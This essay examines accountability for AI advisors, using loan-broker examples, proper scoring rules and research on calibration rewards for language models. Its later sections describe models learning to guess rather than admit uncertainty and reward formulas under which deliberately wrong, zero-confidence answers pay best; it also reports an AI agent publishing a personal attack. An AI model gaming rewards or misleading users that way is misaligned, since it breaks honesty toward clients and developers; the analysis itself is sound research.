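# Making AI advisors accountable for the quality of their advice

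## Why advisors are given a stake, and how AI advisors differ

An advisor gives a forecast or recommendation to a client, who then decides what to do. Professions, markets and courts have developed ways to hold advisors such as doctors, lawyers, accountants and loan brokers accountable for the quality of their advice. These include licences they can lose, pay that depends on results, ratings that customers can read, and lawsuits. Each gives the advisor a *stake*, something to gain or lose depending on how good the advice was. In the past few years, many people have begun taking the same questions to AI chatbots, which are programs built on language models that learn from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. A chatbot has no licence and no money. Anyone who wants its advice to be as dependable as a good professional's must determine which of these arrangements still work when the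 advisor is software, and who should have the stake if the software cannot.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies a fairly settled definition of accountability to AI. An agent is accountable to a forum, such as a court, regulator or manager, if the forum can ask for information about the agent's actions, discuss the answer, and impose a sanction. Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction, but treats sanctions as a means to better conduct later, which for AI involves changing the system.

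### What the client cannot see

A shop owner, for example, might wonder whether to borrow and expand into the unit next door. The owner will gain $40,000 if the expansion works and lose $40,000 if it fails. The owner asks a loan broker for advice because the broker has seen dozens of such expansions and is better at reading the shop's books. This difference in knowledge also creates two problems, which economists call moral hazard and adverse selection.

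Moral hazard is the advisor's temptation to take less care, or to shade the advice, when the client cannot observe it. The broker may skim the books. The broker may also earn a commission only if the owner borrows, a situation that Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Financial Advice*, put into a simple model. Call *f* the extra commission on the loan, *q* the broker's private estimate of the chance that borrowing suits this owner, and *L* the loss that the broker suffers whenever the owner ends up with the unsuitable choice. Recommending the loan brings the broker *f* minus an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*L*. Advising against it brings an expected loss of *qL*. The broker therefore recommends the loan whenever

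*q* > 1/2 − *f*/(2*L*).

With no commission, the threshold is one half, which is where the owner would want it. With a $300 commission, the threshold drops to 35% if an unsuitable loan costs the broker $1,000, and to 12.5% if it costs $400. If it costs $300 or less, the broker recommends the loan to everybody. Inderst and Ottaviani allow the cost *L* to come from fear of liability, fear for a reputation, a professional code, or concern for the client. Whatever its source, the quality of the advice depends on how large *L* is relative to the commission.

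Adverse selection is the client's difficulty in telling good advisors from bad ones before relying on them. Suppose careful advice costs a broker $900 in working time and is worth $1,200 to the owner, while careless advice costs $100 and is worth $200. An owner who cannot tell the two apart and thinks half the brokers are careful will pay at most the average value, $700. Careful brokers cannot work for that, so they leave. Owners notice that the advice has become worse, and the price falls to $200.

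Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, used a standard laboratory market for services whose quality the buyer cannot judge, in which nothing binds the expert to provide the right treatment. Four experts compete for four clients. Each client is equally likely to have a serious or a minor problem and does not know which, but the expert finds out at no cost. The thorough treatment costs the expert 6 points and cures either problem, while the cheap one costs 2 and cures only the minor problem. A cure is worth 10 points to the client. If experts care only about money, theory predicts that they will all give the cheap treatment every time and compete the price down to 3, so clients with a serious problem will pay and not be cured.

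Human participants did better than the theory predicts because experts were more honest and clients more trusting than it assumes. When language models played both roles without a liability rule, no transactions succeeded because the experts priced aggressively and the clients distrusted them. A liability rule, which obliges the expert to solve the client's problem, raised efficiency, but letting clients verify which treatment they had bought did not. Each game lasted a single round, so experts could not build a reputation.

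### Four jobs that accountability does

Giving the shop owner's broker a stake can serve four purposes. First, it motivates the broker: one who will lose $1,000 over a bad loan has a reason to read the books properly and report honestly what is in them. Second, it separates good brokers from careless ones, who avoid arrangements under which bad advice costs them money, or go out of business under them. Third, it helps the owner judge how far to rely on the advice, because a broker's published record or acceptance of a large penalty for error provides some evidence. Fourth, it compensates the owner if the broker or the broker's insurer pays part of the $40,000 after negligent advice.

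An arrangement can do some of the four jobs without doing the others. A fine that the broker pays to the state gives the broker a reason to take care but compensates no one. Insurance compensates the client but may weaken the broker's motive to take care. A public record of past forecasts can help clients tell good brokers from bad ones and decide how much to rely on them, even if no one pays anything.

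Professional law combines several ways of holding advisors accountable. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* (Haupt, 2019) describes a North American framework in which licensing keeps out people who cannot show competence, and the threat of discipline pushes licensed professionals towards the standards of their profession. Fiduciary duties, the legal duties of someone in a position of trust, oblige the professional to act with care and in the client's interest. Malpractice suits let the client recover damages for advice that falls below what the profession accepts. Clients still don't learn much from these mechanisms about how often a particular lawyer's predictions come true.

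### Forecasts, recommendations and calibration

A client can judge how far to rely on advice only if it is in a form that someone can check. Suppose the broker says the expansion has a 70% chance of paying off. One shop's result cannot prove that estimate right or wrong, but a trade association could collect every case in which this broker said 70% and count how many paid off. If about 70% did, the broker is *calibrated*, meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies.

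A calibrated broker can still be nearly useless. If 60% of all shop expansions pay off, a broker who answers "60%" to every owner is perfectly calibrated but tells them nothing specific to their own shops. Scoring formulas that compare each stated probability with the outcome can reward an advisor for distinguishing likely successes from likely failures, as well as for calibration.

A recommendation such as "borrow" combines a forecast, such as "a 65% chance of success", with a judgement about what the client stands to win and lose. For the owner who stands to gain or lose $40,000, borrowing makes sense if the chance of success is above 50%. An owner who has pledged the family home, and could lose $120,000 or gain $40,000, needs a chance above 75%. The same 65% forecast therefore supports opposite recommendations, and nobody can grade either one without knowing the client's circumstances.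 Also, when an owner takes the advice not to borrow, nobody finds out whether the expansion would have worked.

### What an AI advisor lacks, and what it has instead

The blog post *Holding AI Accountable* compares an AI system with a junior analyst at a decent firm. The analyst's name is on the work, a manager will read it, and a nearby colleague may spot a mistake. Repeated errors lead to a missed promotion or dismissal. The post argues that these pressures prevent most of the mistakes that formal review would otherwise have to catch. They don't affect an AI advisor, which has no career and no fear of dismissal. It also has no assets from which to compensate a client who has lost money. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) points out that an AI system that was itself legally liable would need property or insurance from which to pay.

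The nearest thing to pay for a model is the reward used in training by its developer, the company that trains it. The developer's software scores the model's outputs and adjusts its internal numbers so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. These rewards can shape behaviour thoroughly, but training normally ends before the client asks the question. If the shop fails next spring, nothing happens to the model unless the developer collects that outcome and trains on it. A reward can also favour the wrong behaviour. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* notes evidence that training chatbots to be friendly and validating makes them more prone to mistakes and to reinforcing false beliefs. This is a kind of moral hazard, in which the developer's wish for satisfied users distorts the advice as a commission can distort a broker's.

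An AI advisor's aims can also be written down and shown to clients, which is hard to do with a person's. In one of Erlei's experiments, human experts could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective. Many chose to maximize the total benefit to themselves and their clients over their own profit. When clients could see the choice, these experts drew business away from the selfish ones, and the market became very efficient even without a liability rule. The gain disappeared when the choice was hidden.

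AI advisors also differ from human ones because many people consult copies of the same model. The Next Web (2026) reports from a February survey that 44% of US adults have used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. A human broker who misreads leases harms only their own clients, but a model with the same fault harms shop owners everywhere at once. Asking another copy for a second opinion doesn't help, because it has the same fault.

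Identical copies also have an advantage, because testing one copy tests them all. If a broker has given 50 owners a forecast of 70%, the share that came true has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish a true rate of 70% from one of 60%. With 5,000 such forecasts from a model, the margin shrinks to about 1.3 points, provided that the cases are independent and the model did not meet their outcomes in training. An examiner could run those cases in days, before any client relies on the model. But developers replace their models often, and a new model may behave differently from its predecessor under the same brand name, so the old test results do not carry over to it as a broker's twenty years of experience carry over to the next client.

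### From developer to client

Several parties are usually involved between the training of a model and the shop owner's signature on a loan. Suppose a developer trains a general language model. An accounting-software firm licenses it, adds its own instructions, connects it to the shop's ledgers and sells it as a planning assistant. This firm is the *deployer*, the company that offers the model to clients as a product. The shop's accountant runs the assistant, which estimates a 70% chance that expansion will pay off, and forwards the answer to the owner with a line of approval. The owner borrows, and the expansion fails.

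The fault could lie anywhere along that route. The model may be overconfident about small retailers. The software firm may have connected last year's ledgers, the accountant may not have checked, and the owner may have forgotten to mention that the lease runs out in eighteen months. Or the forecast may have been sound, and this was one of the three shops in ten that fail.

The model and each party involved can have a stake in the advice. The developer can train the model on a reward for accurate forecasts, and can face damages or lost sales if the advice is bad. The deployer can owe a refund under its contract or be held liable in court for its product. The accountant can lose a malpractice suit or a licence, and the owner bears any loss the others do not cover. What a stake can improve depends on who holds it. The accountant can reread the books but cannot change the model, which the developer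 can retrain without ever having seen the books.

Haupt argues that the law should regulate the human relationship that the AI system enters, and place new duties on the professional who uses the system. The argument is strong where a professional is involved, which may be more often than clients realize, since 38% of employed US adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they use chatbots for tasks at work. But Haupt accepted that licensing the supervising professional would be enough only while AI rarely gave advice on its own, and that an unsupervised system should need its own licence.

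Unsupervised AI advice had become common by 2026. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of 3,488 US adults surveyed in June use chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (ABC News, 2026) cites a Gallup finding that about one in five Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year used AI for it. It also notes that certified planners have a legal duty to give the most suitable advice, while AI tools have none. In Britain, the law-reform charity JUSTICE found that 233 of 1,428 people with a recent legal dispute (16.3%) had asked a chatbot about it. Only 6% of those users relied on the chatbot alone, and some used it to check up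 on their own solicitor.

Long chains also let each party blame the next. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies use disclaimers and terms of service to shift blame onto other firms or onto users. Its example is OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, whose licence disclaims liability all along the chain. After an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer, for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it.

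### The objection that an AI system cannot suffer loss

Some writers doubt that an AI system can be accountable at all. Nguyen and colleagues reached a version of this conclusion from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, including an engineering manager who said "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". They argue that a sanction works only on someone who can understand or feel its consequences, that an AI system can do neither, and that better engineering will not change this.

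Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, also think something is missing, namely mutual vulnerability. The people whom an AI system affects are vulnerable to it in a way that it is not vulnerable to them. Opaque reasoning and imperfect self-control, the differences people usually name, do not set AI apart, since evidence from cognitive science shows that humans have much the same trouble.

Another interviewee, a professor of computer science, gave the usual reply, which is that if a dog bites you, you sue the owner. Tort law, the law of compensation for harm, already works this way. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that tort law classes AI systems, like dogs, as objects that cannot bear responsibility for damage. Nguyen and colleagues claim only that accountability is out of reach under the current arrangement of parties, systems and institutions. The reply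 is consistent with their claim, because making a named company liable changes that arrangement.

How much the reply achieves depends on what accountability is meant to do. Compensation requires a party with money, and a developer or an insurer can fill that role at least as well as the advisor. Sorting advisors and guiding reliance on them don't require anyone to suffer. A cook who learns that an oven thermometer reads ten degrees high can simply allow for the error. The objection is strongest against punishment. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* distinguishes whether an AI system can deserve punishment from whether it can owe an explanation and justification of its conduct, and a client deciding about a loan has more use for the explanation.

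Motivation is the hard case because a stake on the developer affects the advice only through what the developer does next, such as collecting data on outcomes, changing the rewards, testing the new version, or withdrawing the old one. Kun's account of accountability relies on this step from sanction to update. Haupt was sceptical of it, arguing that discipline aimed at programmers fits less well the more a system's departures from professional standards come from machine learning. A developer may strongly want accurate advice and still not know how to train for it. But it has more reason to find out if it loses money when its model misleads people than if it has disclaimed all liability.

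The reply fails when an AI system has no human owner to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) regards this as the most difficult challenge and suggests finding ways to hold the system itself accountable. Giving the system its own fund would let injured clients collect damages, but it would make the system careful only if someone had also trained it to protect the fund.

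## Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

Somebody has to measure how good a piece of advice was, whoever holds the stake in it. Statisticians and meteorologists began to work out how to do this for probabilities in the 1950s. A *scoring rule* is a formula that takes the probability a forecaster stated and what then happened, and gives a number. The number can serve as a grade, a payment or, for a language model, a training reward. The hard part is choosing a formula under which forecasters do best by stating what they really believe.

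### The Brier and logarithmic scores

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The Brier score is (*r* − *x*)², where *r* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The score is a penalty, so lower is better. A loan broker who gives a shop expansion a 70% chance of success gets a penalty of 0.09 if it succeeds and 0.49 if it fails.

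The logarithmic score, which dates back at least to Good (1952), is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Higher scores are better. The same broker scores −0.36 after a success and −1.20 after a failure. Frongillo and Kash (2012) point out in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* that a forecaster who gives an event zero probability scores minus infinity if it happens.

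Both scores are *strictly proper*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define this to mean that forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true belief, and only by doing so. For the Brier score the proof takes one line of algebra. If the broker believes the chance of success is *p* but states *r*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *r*)².

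The broker cannot change the first term on the right, which depends only on how uncertain the case is. The second term is zero when *r* equals *p* and positive otherwise.

Suppose the owner pays the broker $100 times (1 − penalty), and the broker believes the chance of success is 70%. Reporting 70% earns the broker $91 after a success and $51 after a failure, or $79 on average. Reporting 100% earns $100 after a success and nothing after a failure, or $70 on average, which is $9 less than the honest report earns.

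A simpler formula would pay $100 times the probability that the broker gave to the actual outcome. Gneiting and Raftery grant that this linear score has intuitive appeal, but it is not proper. A broker who believes the probability of success is 70% earns $58 on average by saying 70%, and $70 by saying 100%. In general, the expected payment is $100 × [(1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*r*], which is a straight line in *r*. The broker therefore earns the most by reporting 100% if he thinks success more likely than not and 0% if he thinks it less likely, so the owner would hear only those two numbers.

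### What a false report costs

Strictly proper scores come in endless variety. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the general description of them from McCarthy in 1956 to Gneiting and Raftery, with Savage making them a foundation for the theory of subjective probability in 1971. In Savage's representation, every well-behaved strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event comes from a strictly convex function *G*, a curve that bends upwards everywhere. A forecaster who states *r* receives

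*G*(*r*) + (1 − *r*)*G*′(*r*) if the event happens, and *G*(*r*) − *rG*′(*r*) if it does not,

where *G*′ is the slope of the curve. Averaging these two payments for someone who believes *p* gives *G*(*r*) + (*p* − *r*)*G*′(*r*), which is the height at *p* of the line that touches the curve at *r*. A convex curve lies above all its tangents, so no report can earn more than *G*(*p*), and the honest report earns exactly that.

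Frongillo and Kash explain why the curve of an honest forecaster's expected score must be convex. For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line when plotted against the forecaster's belief. At each belief, an honest report earns the highest score on any of these lines, so the curve is their upper edge, which is always convex.

The cost of misreporting is the gap between the curve and the tangent,

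*G*(*p*) − *G*(*r*) − (*p* − *r*)*G*′(*r*).

For the $100 payment above, with the dollars left out, *G*(*p*) is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) and the gap is (*p* − *r*)². For the logarithmic score, the gap is *p* ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)), which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters most for rare events. If a forecaster believes a disaster has a 1% chance but reports 0.01%, the expected Brier payment falls by about one cent in $100. That is roughly 1/400 of the expected loss from reporting 90% when one believes 70%. Under the logarithmic score, understating the disaster risk loses about a quarter as much as that exaggeration.

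Gneiting and Raftery also describe a result of Schervish (1989) that connects scores to clients' decisions. A false report harms a client only if it moves the probability past the client's threshold, the point at which they would change their choice. Suppose the broker believes 65% and says 80%. An owner who should borrow at anything above 50% would have borrowed anyway. The owner who pledged the family home needs better than 75%, so the false report leads them to borrow and lose $16,000 on average. The Brier penalty is proportional to the average harm across clients whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, if they all have the same total at stake. The logarithmic score gives extra weight to clients with thresholds near 0 or 100%, such as people deciding whether to guard against an unlikely catastrophe.

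All this assumes that someone observes the outcome whatever the client decides, which often fails when the forecast itself determines the decision.

### Calibration and resolution

A strictly proper score also rewards knowing something. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, use a standard way of splitting the average Brier penalty over many forecasts:

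average penalty = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution.

Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event happens. Miscalibration and resolution are calculated by grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often the event happened in that group. Resolution is the average squared gap between that frequency and the base rate. It is large when the forecaster can sort cases into likely and unlikely ones.

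In the trade discussed earlier, 60% of shop expansions pay off. Suppose a careful reading of the shops' accounts would divide the shops into two equal groups, with success rates of 80% and 40%. One broker tells every owner that the chance of success is 60%. A second reads the accounts and gives the correct figure for each group. A third also reads them but exaggerates, saying 95% and 25%.

| What the broker says | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Resolution | Average penalty |
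|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to everyone | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% or 40% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 95% or 25% | 0.24 | 0.0225 | 0.04 | 0.2225 |

The first broker is perfectly calibrated but has the worst score. If each owner stood to gain or lose $40,000, all of them would borrow on the first broker's advice and gain $8,000 each on average. With the second broker's advice, the half with poor prospects would not borrow, and the average gain across all owners would be $12,000. Even the overconfident broker is more useful than the first, because a client who learns that this broker's "95%" means 80% can correct for it.

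The uncertainty term makes raw scores hard to compare between forecasters who face different cases. Meteorologists therefore often use a *skill score*, the proportion by which a forecaster's penalty is lower than the penalty for always stating the base rate. The second broker's skill score is one sixth. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, although Murphy showed in 1973 that for the Brier version, the gain from reporting probabilities that differ from one's beliefs becomes negligible as independent forecasts accumulate.

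### The record of weather forecasters

The US National Weather Service has included probabilities of rain in its public forecasts since 1965. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) concluded from American operational and experimental programmes that forecasters can state such probabilities reliably. Bickel and colleagues later checked almost 13 million forecasts from three providers at 734 stations over two years. In the cooler half of the year, the Weather Service's next-day forecasts averaged 20.1%, and rain fell 21.8% of the time. In the warmer half, the figures were 18.9% and 22.0%. Part of the shortfall may be an artefact, because the Service does not display a 0% chance and seldom displays 10%, and the researchers counted a missing number as zero.

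Averages can hide errors at particular probabilities. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) examined 169,163 forecasts for 42 places. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. But when the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Bickel and Kim suspect the forecasters' software caused the error. Forecasters set the probability indirectly, by changing a verbal description, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", which a program then used to adjust the number.

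People seldom intervened in forecasts for more than six days ahead, and those forecasts were markedly less well calibrated. The forecasts for eight days ahead included 4,082 of 60% but only 95 of 50%, a pattern that the weather could not have produced. The process of getting forecasts to clients distorted them, so giving only the forecaster a stake in their accuracy would have missed part of the problem.

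Weather forecasters see the outcome within days and then forecast again, but few loan brokers get feedback that quickly. The forecasters' record is weak evidence about the effects of paying people by their score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) observes that payment by proper score is rare outside experimental laboratories.

### Paying people by score

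The proof that honest reporting earns the most assumes a forecaster who cares only about average earnings. Many people would accept lower average earnings to reduce their risk. Under the $100 Brier payment, a broker who reports 50% receives $75 whatever happens. A broker who believes the probability is 70% and reports it earns $79 on average but might receive only $51. If that broker's satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, a common way to model risk aversion, the best report is about 65%. Clients would then hear forecasts closer to 50% than the broker's actual beliefs.

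*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) offers a remedy, paying people in chances of winning a fixed prize. A better score raises the chance of winning, so anyone who wants the prize should report honestly, however they feel about risk. In Hossain and Okui's experiments, this method brought reports closer to the true probabilities than the older quadratic payment did.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this remedy on students in Pittsburgh. They chose a red or a blue urn at random, told participants the odds of red, such as eight in ten, and asked how likely red was. A participant who understood the task and wanted to win only had to repeat that number. Reporting a probability *r* of red gave a 1 − (1 − *r*)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red, and a 1 − *r*² chance if it was blue.

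All participants were told that honest answers gave them the best chance of winning. Those who were also shown the chance of winning for each possible answer misreported 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who were not. Only 15% of the first group were truthful in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of the second. Misreports in the first group tended to move towards 50%. One participant said that an answer of 50% still gave a 75% chance of winning the $8 prize.

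Risk aversion does not explain this, since participants' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict who misreported. A better explanation is that a false report costs little and improves the chance of winning in the less likely case. Someone who knows the urn has an 80% chance of being red but says 70% lowers their overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, a loss worth eight cents. In return, their chance of winning rises by 15 percentage points if the urn is blue and falls by only five if it is red. People who dislike the thought of losing on blue may find that a good trade. Giving participants a calculator for the overall chance of winning reduced misreports to 32.5%, so some had probably also misunderstood the odds. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull towards the middle, but it uses the original data and adds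 no new participants.

Paying for accuracy can still help. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which proper scores produced better reports than improper ones, and both did better than no payment. But the advantage isn't dependable. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compared elaborate payment schemes with simply asking people. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the schemes' theoretical benefits did not always lead to better data. For a client paying a human advisor, it seems wiser to use a proper score and say truthfully that honesty pays than to present a table of payoffs.

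### Paying for the work behind a forecast

A broker can repeat a known probability without effort, but has to read the books to form a better one. In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) measure the value of information by the expected improvement it brings to a decision, and the same idea applies to a broker choosing how hard to work. Reading the books lowers the broker's average penalty from 0.24 to 0.20, which is worth $4 if the payment is $100 times (1 − penalty). If the reading costs $800 in working time, the payment has to be at least $20,000 times (1 − penalty) to make it worthwhile.

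The owner can pay far less than that on average, because subtracting a fixed fee from every payment leaves the incentives unchanged. If the owner sets the fee so that the "60% to everyone" broker earns nothing on average, a careful broker earns an average of $800. But the careful broker must pay the owner $8,000 whenever a shop with an 80% forecast fails. Many advisors could not or would not accept that risk.

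A score with a different shape can motivate the same effort for less money. Suppose the broker says only whether this shop's chances are above or below the 60% base rate. "Above" earns two thirds of the prize if the expansion succeeds, "below" earns the whole prize if it fails, and a wrong call earns nothing. A broker who has not read the books expects 40% of the prize either way, while one who has read them expects about 57%, so a prize of $4,800 is enough to cover the $800. The curve *G* for this score is a V with its point at the base rate, so even a little information raises the broker's expected payment well above its minimum. However, the score is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives the broker no reason to distinguish 65% from 95%. Adding a small Brier payment would give the broker a reason to do so.

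One source of information can also change how useful another is. Chen and Waggoner give the example of a barometer, which tells a commuter less about rain once they have seen the clouds. Other sources, such as temperature and dew point, are more informative together than apart. A forecaster paid by score may therefore stop after the first useful source, even if a client with a lot at stake would want a second one checked.

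### Contests with one prize

Organizers often rank forecasters by a proper score and reward only those at the top. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave "superforecaster" status to its top 2%. Ranking undoes the incentive for honesty, because a forecaster who wants to win cares about beating the others rather than their own average score. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) showed that such a forecaster should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe.

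Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two competing forecasters. The first believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which the first thinks has a 20% chance. By reporting 95% instead, the first would win if the event happens, which raises their estimated chance of winning to 80%.

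Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition to predict American college basketball results on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. Landgraf modelled both the games and the entries that rivals were likely to submit, then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". The effort spent outguessing competitors could have gone into better forecasts.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without chance can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. They instead propose a lottery in which more accurate forecasters have a better chance of winning. It adapts an idea from *Elicitation of probabilities using competitive scoring rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), which bases each forecaster's payment on how their score compares with the average of the others. With two forecasters, each could start with a 50% chance of the prize.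 The one with the lower Brier penalty would then gain half the difference between their penalties, and the other would lose the same amount. In the example, the first forecaster would expect a 50.5% chance of winning by honestly saying 80%, and 49.4% by saying 95%.

For a single event, such a lottery picks the winner almost at random. With many independent events, the organizer can hold one lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the probability that the most accurate forecaster wins the prize approaches 1.

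Exaggeration does not always hurt the client. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and others in which the simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. Averaging tends to produce forecasts that are too moderate, and the exaggeration offsets this. But better methods of combining forecasts can make the same correction and work well with honest reports, and a client who consults only one forecaster does not get this benefit from exaggeration.

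## Scoring rules as a training signal for language models

People paid by a proper scoring rule often still misstate their forecasts because they dislike risk or misunderstand the rule. A developer who trains a language model on the same score doesn't have to explain the rule or make the reward attractive, because training uses the score to directly adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Over thousands of rounds, this can give the model a strong tendency to state accurate probabilities, or to exploit a flaw in the scoring formula.

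### How rewarding right answers teaches guessing

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and developers usually measure its error with the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory of why this can leave a model calibrated about whole answers as well as single words. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model generates answers and software rewards the better ones.

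The evidence fits the theory. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that training them to follow instructions and satisfy human raters harms calibration even when accuracy improves. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites "preference collapse" as one explanation, meaning that optimizing for what raters prefer concentrates the model's probability on one answer at the expense of others that might be right.

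The simplest reward in reinforcement learning is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose someone asks the shop owner's planning assistant when the lease allows the tenant to leave, and the model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The reward also doesn't depend on how sure the answer sounds, so stating a date flatly earns as much as stating it hesitantly. A common training method generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so the model learns to guess more often and admit ignorance less often.

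Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, also reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. They prove that when a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, declining to answer is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with made-up claims. Developers who train a model to admit uncertainty may therefore see its benchmark scores fall.

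This happened with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

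Their remedy is to penalize errors and state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a chosen threshold. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. The penalty is 3 points at a threshold of 75% and 9 points at 90%. Four frontier models of 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) all scored below zero on SimpleQA at both penalties, so each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time.

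Kalai and colleagues also tried the simple precaution of generating two answers and abstaining if they disagreed. Under ordinary marking, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. With the penalties stated, it raised all four models' scores. The right penalty depends on the client, since a wrong weight limit for a lift matters more than a wrong acronym. Stating the threshold removes the need to choose a single one, because the same model can then adapt to any threshold.

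### Correctness minus the Brier penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the training reward itself. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, the model reasons in writing, gives an answer, analyses what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Software then checks the answer against the known solution. Writing *z* = 1 for a right answer and *z* = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

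*z* − (*q* − *z*)²,

which is correctness minus the Brier penalty. With a stated confidence of 70%, a right answer earns 0.91 and a wrong one −0.49.

If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

*p* − [*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²] = *p*² − (*p* − *q*)².

The last term disappears when the stated confidence equals the true chance, so an honest answer scores *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right. If two possible dates for leaving the lease have a 60% and a 30% chance of being right, honest answers score 0.36 and 0.09.

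This reward is closely related to the exam with stated penalties. If a model receives credit of *t* for staying silent, a model with confidence *q* answers whenever *t* is below *q*, and answering gains it *z* − *t* compared with silence. Adding up these gains over every value of *t* from 0 to 1 and doubling the total gives 2*qz* − *q*², which is the same reward in another form. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this link. Developers can give more weight to the thresholds that matter most to their clients without losing the incentive for honesty.

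### Rewards that favour deliberate errors

Other proper scores do not always combine safely with a reward for correctness. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier penalty, an honest answer earns

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns nothing for correctness and loses nothing for calibration, because it predicts its own failure perfectly. Its reward is 0. The honest answer's expected reward is negative whenever *p* is below about 0.65, so on any question harder than that, deliberate nonsense pays better.

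The same thing happens below 50% if the Brier penalty counts double, and on every uncertain question if calibration is the only thing rewarded.

| Reward | Honest answer, 20% chance | Honest answer, 50% chance | Honest answer, 80% chance | Wrong on purpose, zero confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | −0.12 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
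| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.30 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier penalty alone | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.16 | 0 |

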